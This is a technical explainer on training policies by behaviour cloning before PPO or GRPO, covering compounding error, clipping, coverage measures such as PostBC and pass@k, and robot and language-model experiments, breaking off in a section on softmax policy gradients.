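# Behaviour cloning before PPO: when an imitation or preference-trained start helps reinforcement learning and when it traps it

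## The two training stages and what counts as help

Behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning is a two-stage method for training robots, game-playing programs and language models. In the first stage, a neural network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. In the second, the network acts on its own, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Many engineers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm OpenAI researchers published in 2017, for the second stage. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this order of training as standard practice from robotics to language.

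A network that can already do part of the task wastes less time on random movement. But reinforcement learning improves the network using the actions it tries, and copying narrows the range of those actions. The first stage can therefore speed up the second or hold it back, and which of these an experiment appears to show depends a good deal on what the experimenter measured.

### Copying the demonstrations

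Take a robot arm that has to push a plug into a socket. A person steers the arm through the job fifty times with a hand controller. Many times a second, a computer records what the camera and joint sensors showed (the state, s) and which small motion the person commanded (the action, a). A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state; here the rule is a neural network. Behaviour cloning (BC) adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the recorded actions, by minimising

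L = −E[ log π(a | s) ]

where E stands for the average over all recorded pairs of state and action. *CADET* (2026), which trains a policy to route the connections on circuit boards, uses exactly this loss before it turns to PPO. A recorded action to which the network gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest where the network disagrees most with the person. An arm's actions are continuous numbers, and its network typically outputs the mean of a bell curve. If the width of the curve stays fixed, minimising the loss comes down to minimising the squared distance between the person's motion and that mean. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, cloned their simulated robots this way.

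Neither the plug nor the socket appears in the loss. A clumsy demonstration counts as much as a clean one.

When the arm moves by itself, it may drift two centimetres to the left of every path the person took. The recordings contain nothing like this state, so the network's output there is close to guesswork, and the next motion may carry the arm further off. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the clone errs with probability p per step on the states the demonstrator visited, its expected extra cost over T steps can reach T²p. This is because a first error can come at any of T steps, with probability p each time, and the clone may then go wrong on every remaining step, of which there are up to T. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, errors without after-effects would cause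 an average of one bad step per attempt, while the bound allows for up to 100.

That is a worst case, and later work has proved milder results in some settings and harsher ones in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with the logarithmic loss above, the clone's shortfall need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward has a fixed range and the family of policies contains the expert and is simple enough to learn. Their clones of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse on long tasks than on short ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for machines like the arm, the error of a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system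 damps small disturbances by itself. Robot engineers often have the network output several motions at a time (action chunking) or use diffusion models as policies, and both practices seem to reduce this problem.

The pessimistic theorem is more relevant to the plug and socket. The optimistic analysis requires the clone to match the expert in a sense that Simchowitz and colleagues show is unattainable for deterministic experts with continuous actions. But their theorem concerns the worst-case systems in a family, and the walker example suggests that ordinary ones can be easier.

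Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the clone acts, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the clone retrains on everything collected so far. This works, but it takes many more hours of the expert's time. Reinforcement learning also trains on the states the clone reaches, but it uses a reward instead of the expert's corrections.

### Improving the copy with PPO

Reinforcement learning now begins with the clone as its initial policy. The clone runs the arm for many attempts, or rollouts, and a sensor gives each one a reward of 1 if the plug seats and 0 otherwise.

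The reinforcement learning stage that follows updates the network in a similar way to cloning. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write both kinds of training as maximising log π(a | s) multiplied by a weight. In behaviour cloning, the states and actions come from the teacher, and the weight is always 1. In reinforcement learning, they come from the policy's own rollouts, and the weight is the advantage, A, which measures how much better an action turned out than a baseline predicted. A negative advantage lowers the action's probability.

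The baseline comes from the critic, a network V(s) that predicts the return (the total future reward) expected from a state. Say the plug hovers near the socket and the critic predicts 0.3. One motion later the plug touches the rim and the prediction is 0.5. The motion earned an advantage of about +0.2, although no reward has arrived yet. In symbols, with R for the reward on that step, s′ for the new state and γ for a discount factor at or just below 1:

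A = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

This estimate depends entirely on the critic, so a bad critic makes it wrong. The alternative is to wait until the rollout ends and subtract V(s) from the reward the arm actually earned. That avoids relying on the critic's later predictions, but it is noisy because luck in later steps gets credited to this one. PPO normally blends the two using generalized advantage estimation, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives a readable derivation. The critic learns by reducing the squared gap between its predictions and the returns. Cloning does not train the critic, so *CADET* warms it up separately before the policy starts to change.

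Rollouts are expensive, so PPO makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. Done carelessly, this overshoots. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore track the ratio r between an action's probability under the policy in training and its probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min( rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A )

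where clip holds r between its two limits and ε is a small constant, often 0.2. Take a motion that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that. If the advantage is negative, the gain stops at 0.08. The min is there for updates that went the wrong way. A bad motion that has somehow climbed to 0.15 has r = 1.5, the min picks the unclipped (worse) value, and the gradient still pulls the probability back down. None of this is a hard wall. Changes made for other states can carry a ratio past the limit, and clipping only removes the reward for going further.

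Clipping still makes a large difference. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The negative average is due in large part to one task, on which the unclipped version scored far below random.

PPO can also add an entropy bonus, a small multiple of the policy's entropy, to its objective so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are and equals −Σ π log π, summed over the actions. A fifty-fifty choice between two actions has entropy 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.06. Schulman and colleagues left the bonus out on those seven robot tasks. Many two-stage pipelines also add a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen reference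 policy, often the clone.

### Language models are cloned policies too

Behaviour cloning carries over from robot arms to language models almost unchanged. In Zheng and colleagues' description, the state is the dialogue so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A written solution to a maths problem is then a demonstration several hundred steps long. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the sum of −log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over such solutions, which is the behaviour cloning loss. Li and colleagues describe the same drift in software-repairing agents, where small early mistakes lead to situations that the teacher's recordings do not cover.

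A robot policy trained "from scratch" starts with random numbers in its network, but a language model without SFT, called a base model, has already been trained to predict the next token of an enormous amount of existing text. Wagenmaker and colleagues rightly count this training as behaviour cloning too. It gives the base model a head start that a randomly initialised game agent lacks. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that its base model, before any fine-tuning on instructions, solved 31.4% of the problems in the MATH benchmark when it saw a few worked examples and could write Python. Direct RL, meaning reinforcement learning on a base model with no SFT in between, therefore skips only a second round of imitation, and its success is not evidence that imitation was unnecessary. Some pipelines put a different step before PPO, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the model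 to pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Much recent work on language models uses a relative of PPO. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to remove the critic, which for a language model is usually a second network of similar size. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty, if there is one. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping.

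GRPO results may not hold for PPO, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the two losses as very similar. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of computing advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, keeping the rest of the policy's objective the same. PPO generally led when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO often caught up or overtook it as the batches grew. In maths, GRPO beat the version of PPO that relied most on its critic once batches reached 1,024 answers, but it only drew level with the two versions that relied on the critic less. In a simulated running task with 200 steps, those two versions were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 rollouts per update.

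If a weak starting model fails a hard problem on every attempt, GRPO's advantages for that problem are all zero, whereas PPO's critic can give even a single failed attempt a nonzero advantage. Better demonstrations might therefore matter more under one algorithm than the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, also separates the algorithms by domain, listing robotics, games and control as typical for clipped PPO and reasoning as typical for GRPO.

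### What counts as help

A report that cloning "helped" PPO may mean that PPO reached a set score with fewer samples. Kernbach and colleagues measured this on 15 simulated robot tasks, including the demonstration steps in the count. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, PPO needed 588,000 steps to reach the target from scratch and 87,000 when it started from a clone. The saving was much smaller in Reacher, a simple arm, where the count fell from 272,000 to about 197,000. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning and stopped at 65% of the target, and the count leaves out the steps used to train them. That seems fair if the demonstrator stands in for a human who already knows the task, and generous to cloning otherwise. Training also ended at the target, so the results don't show which starting point would have been better in the long run.

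"Helped" can also mean a higher final score for the same total budget, including demonstrations. Testing this requires a comparison with PPO that had no cloned start, but reports often compare the scores before and after PPO instead. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot model fine-tuned on ten demonstrations scored 0.70 on average, and a mix of PPO and continued cloning raised that to 0.93. The second stage improved on the first, but these two scores don't measure whether the first stage helped the second. *CADET* does include PPO from a random start on the same circuit boards. However, as the paper acknowledges, it compares whole procedures, including their optimisation settings, so a difference may not come from the cloning alone.

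The strongest claim is that the cloned start gave PPO access to a solution it would otherwise never have found. If the only reward is for a seated plug, a randomly moving arm may never earn one, and then no rollout is better than any other. A clone that succeeds one time in fifty gives PPO some successful rollouts to learn from. But it is hard to establish that PPO would never have found the solution without the clone. In the tests by Kernbach and colleagues, PPO from scratch missed the target in nine of the 15 tasks within one million steps, and nobody knows in how many of those nine it would have reached the target within three million.

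These meanings can pull apart within a single experiment. Here are two invented learning curves for the arm, C for PPO from a clone, S for PPO from scratch, and X where they meet:

```
success rate
 90% |                              S
 80% |                         S
 70% |          C    C    X    C    C
 60% |     C
 50% |
 40% |C              S
 30% |
 20% |
 10% |          S
  0% |S    S
     +--------------------------------
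      0    1    2    3    4    5    6
           million steps of practice
```

The same data support different correct conclusions about whether cloning helped, depending on the measure. Cloning cut the practice the arm needed to reach 60% from nearly four million steps to one million, but the cloned arm never reached 80%. After three million steps, the arm was at 70% with cloning and 40% without it. After six million, it was at 70% with cloning and 90% without it. Averaged over the seven points, the figures were 64% with cloning and 41% without it.

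The choice of measure can change the ranking in real experiments too. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. Judged by average reward over the whole of training, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. Judged by the last 100 episodes, PPO won 19 and ACER won 28. The experiment compared algorithms rather than starting points, but the same reversal can happen when comparing starting points. A cloned start is especially susceptible because its advantage comes early in training.

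### What counts as a trap

People say that cloning trapped the policy when they see a flat stretch like the one in the C curve. Suppose the person always brought the plug in from the left, where the cable gets in the way and seven in ten attempts succeed, although nine in ten would succeed from the right. Why doesn't PPO switch sides?

One possibility is that the arm never tries moving to the right. PPO's objective contains only actions that occurred in rollouts, so a motion that never occurs has no advantage estimate, and nothing raises its probability directly. A Gaussian policy makes no motion impossible, but the density ten standard deviations from the mean is e⁻⁵⁰ times the density at the peak, so a motion that far out will almost certainly never be sampled. The initial policy then lacks coverage, meaning that it gives too little probability to the behaviours that good performance needs.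 It can still escape in some cases, because making poor motions less likely makes others more likely, and the mean can move gradually to the right if each small shift earns slightly more reward. The policy is stuck when none of the motions it tries leads in that direction.

The other possibility is that the arm does approach from the right, but too rarely to learn from it in time. Suppose one rollout in a thousand comes from that side. A batch of 2,000 rollouts then contains about two from the right, with an average advantage of +0.2 (0.9 against a baseline of 0.7). The other 1,998 come from the left, and their advantages are larger in size but nearly cancel. The batch therefore does contain a signal favouring the right, but noise from the left rollouts mostly hides it. In this case more practice could get the policy unstuck, and the C curve might start to climb again if the chart covered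 more training. If the arm never approaches from the right, more of the same practice may not help.

The two cases look identical on a learning curve. Researchers can try to tell them apart by sampling many attempts from the initial policy before reinforcement learning starts and looking for the good behaviour among them. For language models, they use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. Pass@k can show that a behaviour is present but can't prove that it is absent, because a model that fails all hundred attempts might still solve the problem once in a million.

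The same measure helps show what reinforcement learning added. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO after SFT raised accuracy under majority voting but not pass@k. It made correct answers more frequent on problems that the fine-tuned model could already sometimes solve. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in early 2024. The paper suggests that the gain was so narrow because the reinforcement learning stage reused questions from the SFT data and used a basic method to sample answers.

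## Coverage and the behaviours a cloned policy can still produce

Imitation has its clearest advantage when a task gives no reward until the policy has made a long run of correct choices. Suppose a game character must pick the right one of four actions twenty times in a row to earn a reward. A random policy succeeds once in 4²⁰ attempts, or about once in 10¹². At a thousand attempts per second, the first success takes 35 years on average. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the rewards give PPO no basis for favouring one attempt over another. A clone that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step succeeds on 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its attempts, so PPO has successes to learn from in its first batch.

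Even a poor clone helps if it occasionally completes the task. If it gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time, about one attempt in 1,250 succeeds, so a batch of a few thousand will usually contain a success. At 50% per step, the rate falls to about one in a million, which is far too low for a real robot but might be enough in a fast simulator.

This assumes that the clone's mistakes are spread evenly across steps. If it is right 90% of the time at nineteen steps and never takes the right action at the twentieth, its average accuracy is 85.5%, but it never earns the reward. The smallest probability that the clone gives to any action the task needs is therefore the main concern, and average accuracy over the demonstrations doesn't show it.

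### Actions missing from the demonstrations

Wagenmaker and colleagues turn this worry into a definition. A policy π has demonstrator action coverage g if, for every state s and every action a,

π(a | s) ≥ g × (the demonstrator's probability of a in s)

If g = 0.1, the cloned policy takes each action at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does in the same state, so an action the demonstrator takes half the time has a probability of at least 5%. Collecting examples of any of the demonstrator's actions then takes, on average, at most ten times as many visits to the state as it would with the demonstrator acting. If no g above zero works, the demonstrator takes some action that the policy never takes.

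Plain cloning can easily end up there. Say the recordings pass through a certain state ten times, five actions are possible, and the person tilts the plug 10% of the time. The chance that none of the ten recordings contains a tilt is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For a policy stored as a simple table, minimising the cloning loss gives each action its share of the recordings,

T(s, a) / T(s)

where T(s) counts the recordings of state s and T(s, a) counts those in which the person then took action a. If the tilt never came up, its probability is 0 and PPO will never see it.

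Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that when a clone gives an action zero probability, reinforcement learning from its rollouts can fail to find a near-optimal policy. They construct two tasks that are indistinguishable from the clone's rollouts. However many rollouts a learner collects, on at least one of the tasks its final policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.5 on average, where the reward per step is at most 1. This is an existence proof, and on many real tasks the missing action is just another way of doing the same thing, so losing it does no harm. A neural network also rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the learner more often waits a long time to sample the action and then learns slowly from it.

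Having the policy pick a random action some fraction α of the time restores coverage, but it adds noise in every state, including those where the demonstrations leave no doubt about what to do. Suppose the task has nineteen other steps, and at each one a thousand recordings show the same action and any other action fails. Giving the missing tilt a probability of 1/15 requires an α of 1/3, and the policy then gets through the other nineteen steps 0.3% of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove more generally that, on some tasks, the more demonstrations there are, the less coverage can come from noise weak enough to preserve the clone's performance guarantee, because noise lowers a better clone's performance more.

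Their own method, Posterior Behavioral Cloning (PostBC), starts from the assumption that the demonstrator could be doing anything, updates it with the recordings, and averages over the behaviours that remain plausible. For a table this has a very simple result:

(T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

where A is the number of actions. It amounts to adding one imaginary recording of every action. The missing tilt gets 1/15, or 6.7%. At a step with a thousand identical recordings, the right action keeps 1,001/1,005, and the policy gets through nineteen such steps 93% of the time. Most of the added randomness goes to the states where the data is thin.

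At those states, the posterior policy lowers the probability of an action that appears in six of the ten recordings from 60% to 47%. PostBC therefore mixes a small share of the posterior policy into the plain clone. In the paper's theorem, the share for a task with 5 actions and 20 steps is 1/20, which leaves the common action at 59% and gives the tilt, which appears in none of the recordings, a 1 in 300 chance. The mixture matches the clone's performance guarantee up to a constant factor. For actions that the demonstrator takes rarely, its coverage is around 1/(A + H), where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. The paper also proves that no method with the same guarantee can achieve coverage much better than 1/A.

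However, the definition compares the clone only with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator always brings the plug in from the left, the probability of an approach from the right is zero, and a clone that never goes right meets the condition perfectly. The posterior formula adds an imaginary recording of an approach from the right, but that recording counts for less as real ones accumulate, so more demonstrations of the same habit make the alternative harder to find. After a thousand approaches from the left, an approach from the right has a probability of about one in a thousand.

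### Posterior Behavioral Cloning on robots

A robot arm's motions are continuous, so they can't be counted. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train a group of networks (around 100 worked best in one test), each on a randomly resampled copy of the demonstrations. Where the networks' predictions differ, the data must be thin, so the team adds extra noise to the recorded motions there before training the final policy on them. The final policy is a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a motion step by step.

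The cloned diffusion policy was fine-tuned in three ways. DPPO, a version of PPO for diffusion policies, changes the policy's weights. DSRL leaves the weights frozen and learns which starting noise to feed the policy. Best-of-N also leaves the weights frozen. It samples several motions and performs the one with the highest value according to a Q-function, a network that predicts the return after a particular action in a particular state.

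The DPPO result is the closest to ordinary PPO. On Square, a Robomimic simulator task in which the arm fits a nut onto a peg, DPPO needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success when it started from PostBC instead of plain cloning. With DSRL, PostBC gave a clear gain on Square and modest gains on two easier tasks, Lift and Can. On seven kitchen tasks in another simulator, Libero, DSRL made good progress from PostBC but failed from the plain clone.

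For Best-of-N they report success rates before fine-tuning and after it, here with 2,000 rollouts to train the Q-function:

| Task | Plain cloning | Cloning with uniform noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% → 68.1% | 68.0% → 76.1% | 69.7% → 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% → 76.9% | 42.3% → 82.4% | 44.7% → 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% → 54.4% | 17.8% → 54.2% | 18.1% → 56.8% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2% → 36.3% | 20.9% → 47.6% | 23.5% → 63.4% |

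PostBC finishes first in every row, by a wide margin on Libero and a narrow one on Square. But uniform noise does better than the theory suggests. On Libero it lowers performance by about one point before fine-tuning and achieves about 40% of PostBC's gain after it. With only 1,000 rollouts, it beat PostBC on Can, 77.9% to 75.0%. The theorem about uniform noise describes a worst case, and these tasks are evidently far from it.

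On a real WidowX arm, plain cloning and PostBC policies were trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then improved using Best-of-N with 100 rollouts. Plain cloning rose from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and PostBC from 7 to 13. When the task was only to pick up a banana, plain cloning rose from 2 to 10 and PostBC from 4 to 16. With 20 trials per figure, the difference between the two methods on the banana task could be luck.

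Why does the wider policy help? It might collect better data, or it might simply offer the Q-function better motions to choose from. In Best-of-N one can separate these, because one policy can collect the rollouts and another can supply the candidates. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried all four combinations on Lift:

| Collects the rollouts | Supplies the candidate motions | Success |
|---|---|---|
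| Plain clone | Plain clone | 68.1% |
| Plain clone | PostBC | 82.7% |
| PostBC | Plain clone | 29.4% |
| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3% |

The result depends on which policy supplies the candidate motions at test time. When PostBC supplied them, data from the plain clone was just as good. The 29.4% is odd, since the plain clone reaches 71.0% without fine-tuning. Perhaps a Q-function trained on one policy's motions gives inaccurate values for another's. Lift is also a slightly awkward choice for this test, because it is the one task where Best-of-N made the plain clone worse.

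Some evidence suggests that the data matters too. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026), motions sampled from one cloned policy clustered tightly, while those from three policies trained on the same demonstrations spread out much more. A Q-function trained on the single policy's rollouts assigned nearly the same value to every motion, so it gave little basis for choosing between them. In PPO, the policy that collects the data is also the one that improves, so the Lift experiment cannot explain the DPPO result.

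Two groups have since compared PostBC with their own methods and reported less favourable results. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained cloned policies on five simulated manipulation tasks and gave each policy ten attempts from the same starting position. PostBC was more likely than a standard clone to succeed at least once in the ten attempts, as better coverage should allow. On some tasks, though, it was less likely to succeed on a single attempt, a loss that Wagenmaker and colleagues had not found. Sun and colleagues suspect that the shifted motions sometimes no longer fit what the camera shows.

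Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, tested situations outside the demonstrations, using a block-moving task with unfamiliar starting positions. PostBC and plain cloning both failed on every attempt, and DSRL made about the same progress from either one. They attribute this to "dithering": PostBC's noise is independent from one moment to the next, so the arm jitters when it should be trying a different movement. Their alternative adds noise to the policy's inputs, so that the policy reuses whole motions from similar situations. With fine-tuning, it reached nearly 100% success on the same task. This seems a fair criticism of PostBC as a way of exploring new situations, but it doesn't contradict the theory, which only guarantees coverage of what the demonstrator would do.

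### Coverage in language models

A language model can assign a reasonable probability to every token of a good answer and still almost never write the whole answer. Theorists therefore usually define coverage over complete answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

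over all prompts x and answers y. Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning, and π* is the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a KL penalty of strength β. If π* writes a certain proof half the time and π_ref writes it once in a million answers, C is at least 500,000. Roughly speaking, C is how many answers one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up by chance.

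Their theorem is a lower bound on computation. In the worst case, any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) samples, where R is the maximum reward. The exp(R/β) term appears because the KL penalty prevents π* from raising any answer's probability by more than that factor. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A strong penalty thus reduces the sampling needed by keeping π* closer to the model.

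Coverage is not necessary, however, for limiting the number of answers that somebody has to grade. An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to its training objective, which rewards the model for producing informative answers. The number of graded answers it needs doesn't depend on C, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues give another algorithm, SpannerSampling, which also needs few graded answers and whose running time grows only polynomially with C. Exploration can therefore reduce the amount of grading, but it doesn't remove the need for sampling.

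PPO has neither of these devices. Foster and colleagues list it among the methods that explore passively, learning only from what the current policy happens to produce. For an online version of DPO, a simple method of this type, even the number of graded answers has to grow with C in the worst case. All of these results are for a simplified model in which only the last layer is trained.

They also show that, under further assumptions, an algorithm that restarts from partial answers can rely on coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. In the twenty-choice game with a random starting policy, this would shrink the relevant factor from 4²⁰ to 4.

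Nobody can compute C for a real model, because π* is unknown. The training loss is easy to compute, but in *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain why a low loss often doesn't mean good coverage. They define a coverage profile as the share of answers in the training distribution to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. If the profile is 5% at N = 100, 5% of those answers are at least a hundred times too rare in the model's output. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when sampling about N answers and keeping the best. For GRPO and similar methods, they regard coverage as probably necessary but "less well understood".

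Language models train on cross-entropy, which is an average of log probabilities. The coverage profile describes the tail of the same quantity, which the average can predict poorly. One reason is that error adds up over long answers. A model that is off by 0.01 per token is off by 10 over a thousand tokens, and the standard formula for converting this error into coverage gives about e¹⁰⁰ as the number of samples needed to reduce the share of missed answers to 10%. In a graph puzzle that Chen and colleagues used as a test, the accumulated error grew in proportion to the length of the answers, but the coverage profile at the end of training was the same for short and long ones.

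Rare events distort the loss in a different way. If a coin lands heads 1% of the time, a sample of fifty flips has a 60% chance of containing no heads, and a model trained on such a sample gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss on future flips is infinite, even though it misses only 1% of outcomes. In both cases the loss makes the model look worse than it is. The opposite also happened on the graph puzzle, where the model kept getting closer to the training distribution while its coverage began to get worse.

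The main theorem of Chen and colleagues is encouraging for imitation because it shows that maximising the likelihood of the training data improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, and without the penalty for long answers. The apparent conflict with the result about the missing tilt comes from how the two papers measure coverage. The coin that never showed heads and the tilt that nobody recorded are both outcomes missing from the data, but Chen and colleagues average over all answers and disregard the missing 1%, whereas Wagenmaker and colleagues require coverage in every state.

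Whether to use the average or the stricter measure of coverage depends on which behaviours earn reward. If 10% of the training answers to a problem are correct, a model that can't produce 1% of the answers has lost at most a tenth of the correct ones and can still find the rest. If that 1% contained all the correct answers, the model has none left to find. The average seems more useful for a large language model with an enormous amount of data, and the stricter measure for a robot with ten demonstrations and one awkward state it can't avoid.

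### Raising and lowering a behaviour before reinforcement learning

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by changing it on purpose. They chose a target sentence, a version of the "box of chocolates" line from *Forrest Gump*, and measured how often each of four small Qwen models produced it. They made one copy of each model more likely to say it, by fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% target and 80% other film quotes. They made another copy less likely to say it, by training to increase the loss on the target. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a reward for the exact sentence. They describe the training loop generically, with "an RL algorithm of choice" and a KL penalty, so the results don't belong to PPO or GRPO in particular. These are the probabilities of the target before and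 after:

| Model | Raised first | Unmodified | Lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every model that started above 3% ended above 90%, and every model that started at zero stayed there. Training a model to increase its loss may damage it in other ways, so the last column is less convincing by itself. But the unmodified Qwen3-8B also started at zero and learned nothing. The Qwen2-7B base model stayed on a plateau for about 40 training steps before it improved, so a flat curve early in training didn't mean that a model would never improve.

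They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a dense one, which gives partial credit according to how many letters separate the output from the target. Qwen3-1.7B now reached 48.8% where it had reached 10.0%. A second experiment used one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and gave a model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct partial credit for five intermediate steps:

| Reward | Raised first | Unmodified | Lowered first |
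|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Correct answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0.0% |

When the reward gave partial credit, the unmodified model did slightly better than the one that had practised the solution. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours the starting model almost never shows.

Their results support a weaker claim, because at 3.9% a set of 128 attempts would almost always include a correct one, so the model could already produce the solution. From a start of 0.00%, partial credit failed as completely as the strict reward. The suppressed model in the mathematics experiment raised its average reward to about 0.6, which is the reward for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for answering 118 when the answer is 117. It seems to have relearned most of the solution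 without ever writing the final number. The reward also needed a second language model as a judge and a list of steps written for this one problem, and few tasks have these.

Dense rewards get around missing coverage in other settings. PPO can train the simulated one-legged Hopper from random weights because the simulator rewards any forward progress. A random policy has essentially no chance of producing a good run of hops, but some of its stumbles go further than others, and PPO only needs the policy to cover the next small improvement. A misspelt film quote can serve as a similar small step, provided the model writes anything resembling the quote.

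In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether it is enough for a model to know the parts of a solution before reinforcement learning. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the digits and one that adds three to the first digit. The models learned both to near-perfect accuracy but saw no mixed sequences. Qu then trained them with GRPO on problems that each required a sequence of two to four operations. Before GRPO, none of the three solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, and two of them, both Qwen models, were still at zero afterwards. When Qu added 100 worked examples of mixed sequences to the initial training, Qwen3-1.7B could sometimes produce a full solution before GRPO, scoring 6.4%, and GRPO raised its score to 45.2%.

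The third model, Gemma-3-1B, climbed from zero to 47.6%. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If those were its only successes, its success rate was about one in 21,000, and a test of 9,600 attempts would miss a behaviour that rare more than half the time. Such a miss matters when reinforcement learning draws many more samples than the test.

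The comparison also shows that there is no universal threshold for the starting success rate. Gemma began to learn from a far lower rate than the 0.48% at which Qwen3-1.7B struggled with the film quote, perhaps because Gemma's problems varied in length and a lucky success on a short one helped with the rest. In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, two models with nearly the same starting probability had very different results under a strict reward. One started at 3.5% and learned the quote almost perfectly, while the other started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2% on the mathematics problem. The second model initially answered correctly about once in 26 attempts, so a shortage of first successes is unlikely to fully explain its result.

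Robot experiments also suggest that coverage is only part of what makes a policy easy to improve. Sun and colleagues found that, among policies with similar single-attempt scores, those more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts improved more under reinforcement learning. When single-attempt scores differed, the ranking depended on the task and on how much training followed.

*From Prior to Pro* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning goes faster when a policy already gives good motions a fair probability, and when it keeps making the same mistakes, because a small correction can then fix many failures at once. Policies that failed in more varied ways improved less, even when they started with a higher success rate. This is a reason for caution about indiscriminately widening the range of motions a clone produces, since the extra motions include new ways to fail.

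## Why PPO is slow to leave a confident wrong policy

Even when a clone sometimes produces the better behaviour, reinforcement learning can take a very long time to make it common. The mathematics problem that Clay and colleagues used may be an example, although their experiment doesn't establish the cause. For simple policies, the mathematics of the update explains how learning can be this slow, and PPO's clip can slow it further.

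### The gradient near a deterministic policy

Reduce the robot arm's task to a single decision, approaching from the left (70% success) or from the right (90%). The policy stores a score θ(a) for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

p(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

where the sum runs over all options b. Raising θ(a) by a small amount δ adds δ × p(a)(1 − p(a)) to the probability of a, and takes δ × p(a)p(b) from every other option b. If R(a) is the reward for a and R̄ is the average reward under the current policy, these changes together raise R̄ by δ times

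p(a) × (R(a) − R̄)

This is the exact gradient for a problem with one state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) builds its analysis on it. The first factor is there because the policy learns from an option only as often as it tries it, and the second is the advantage.

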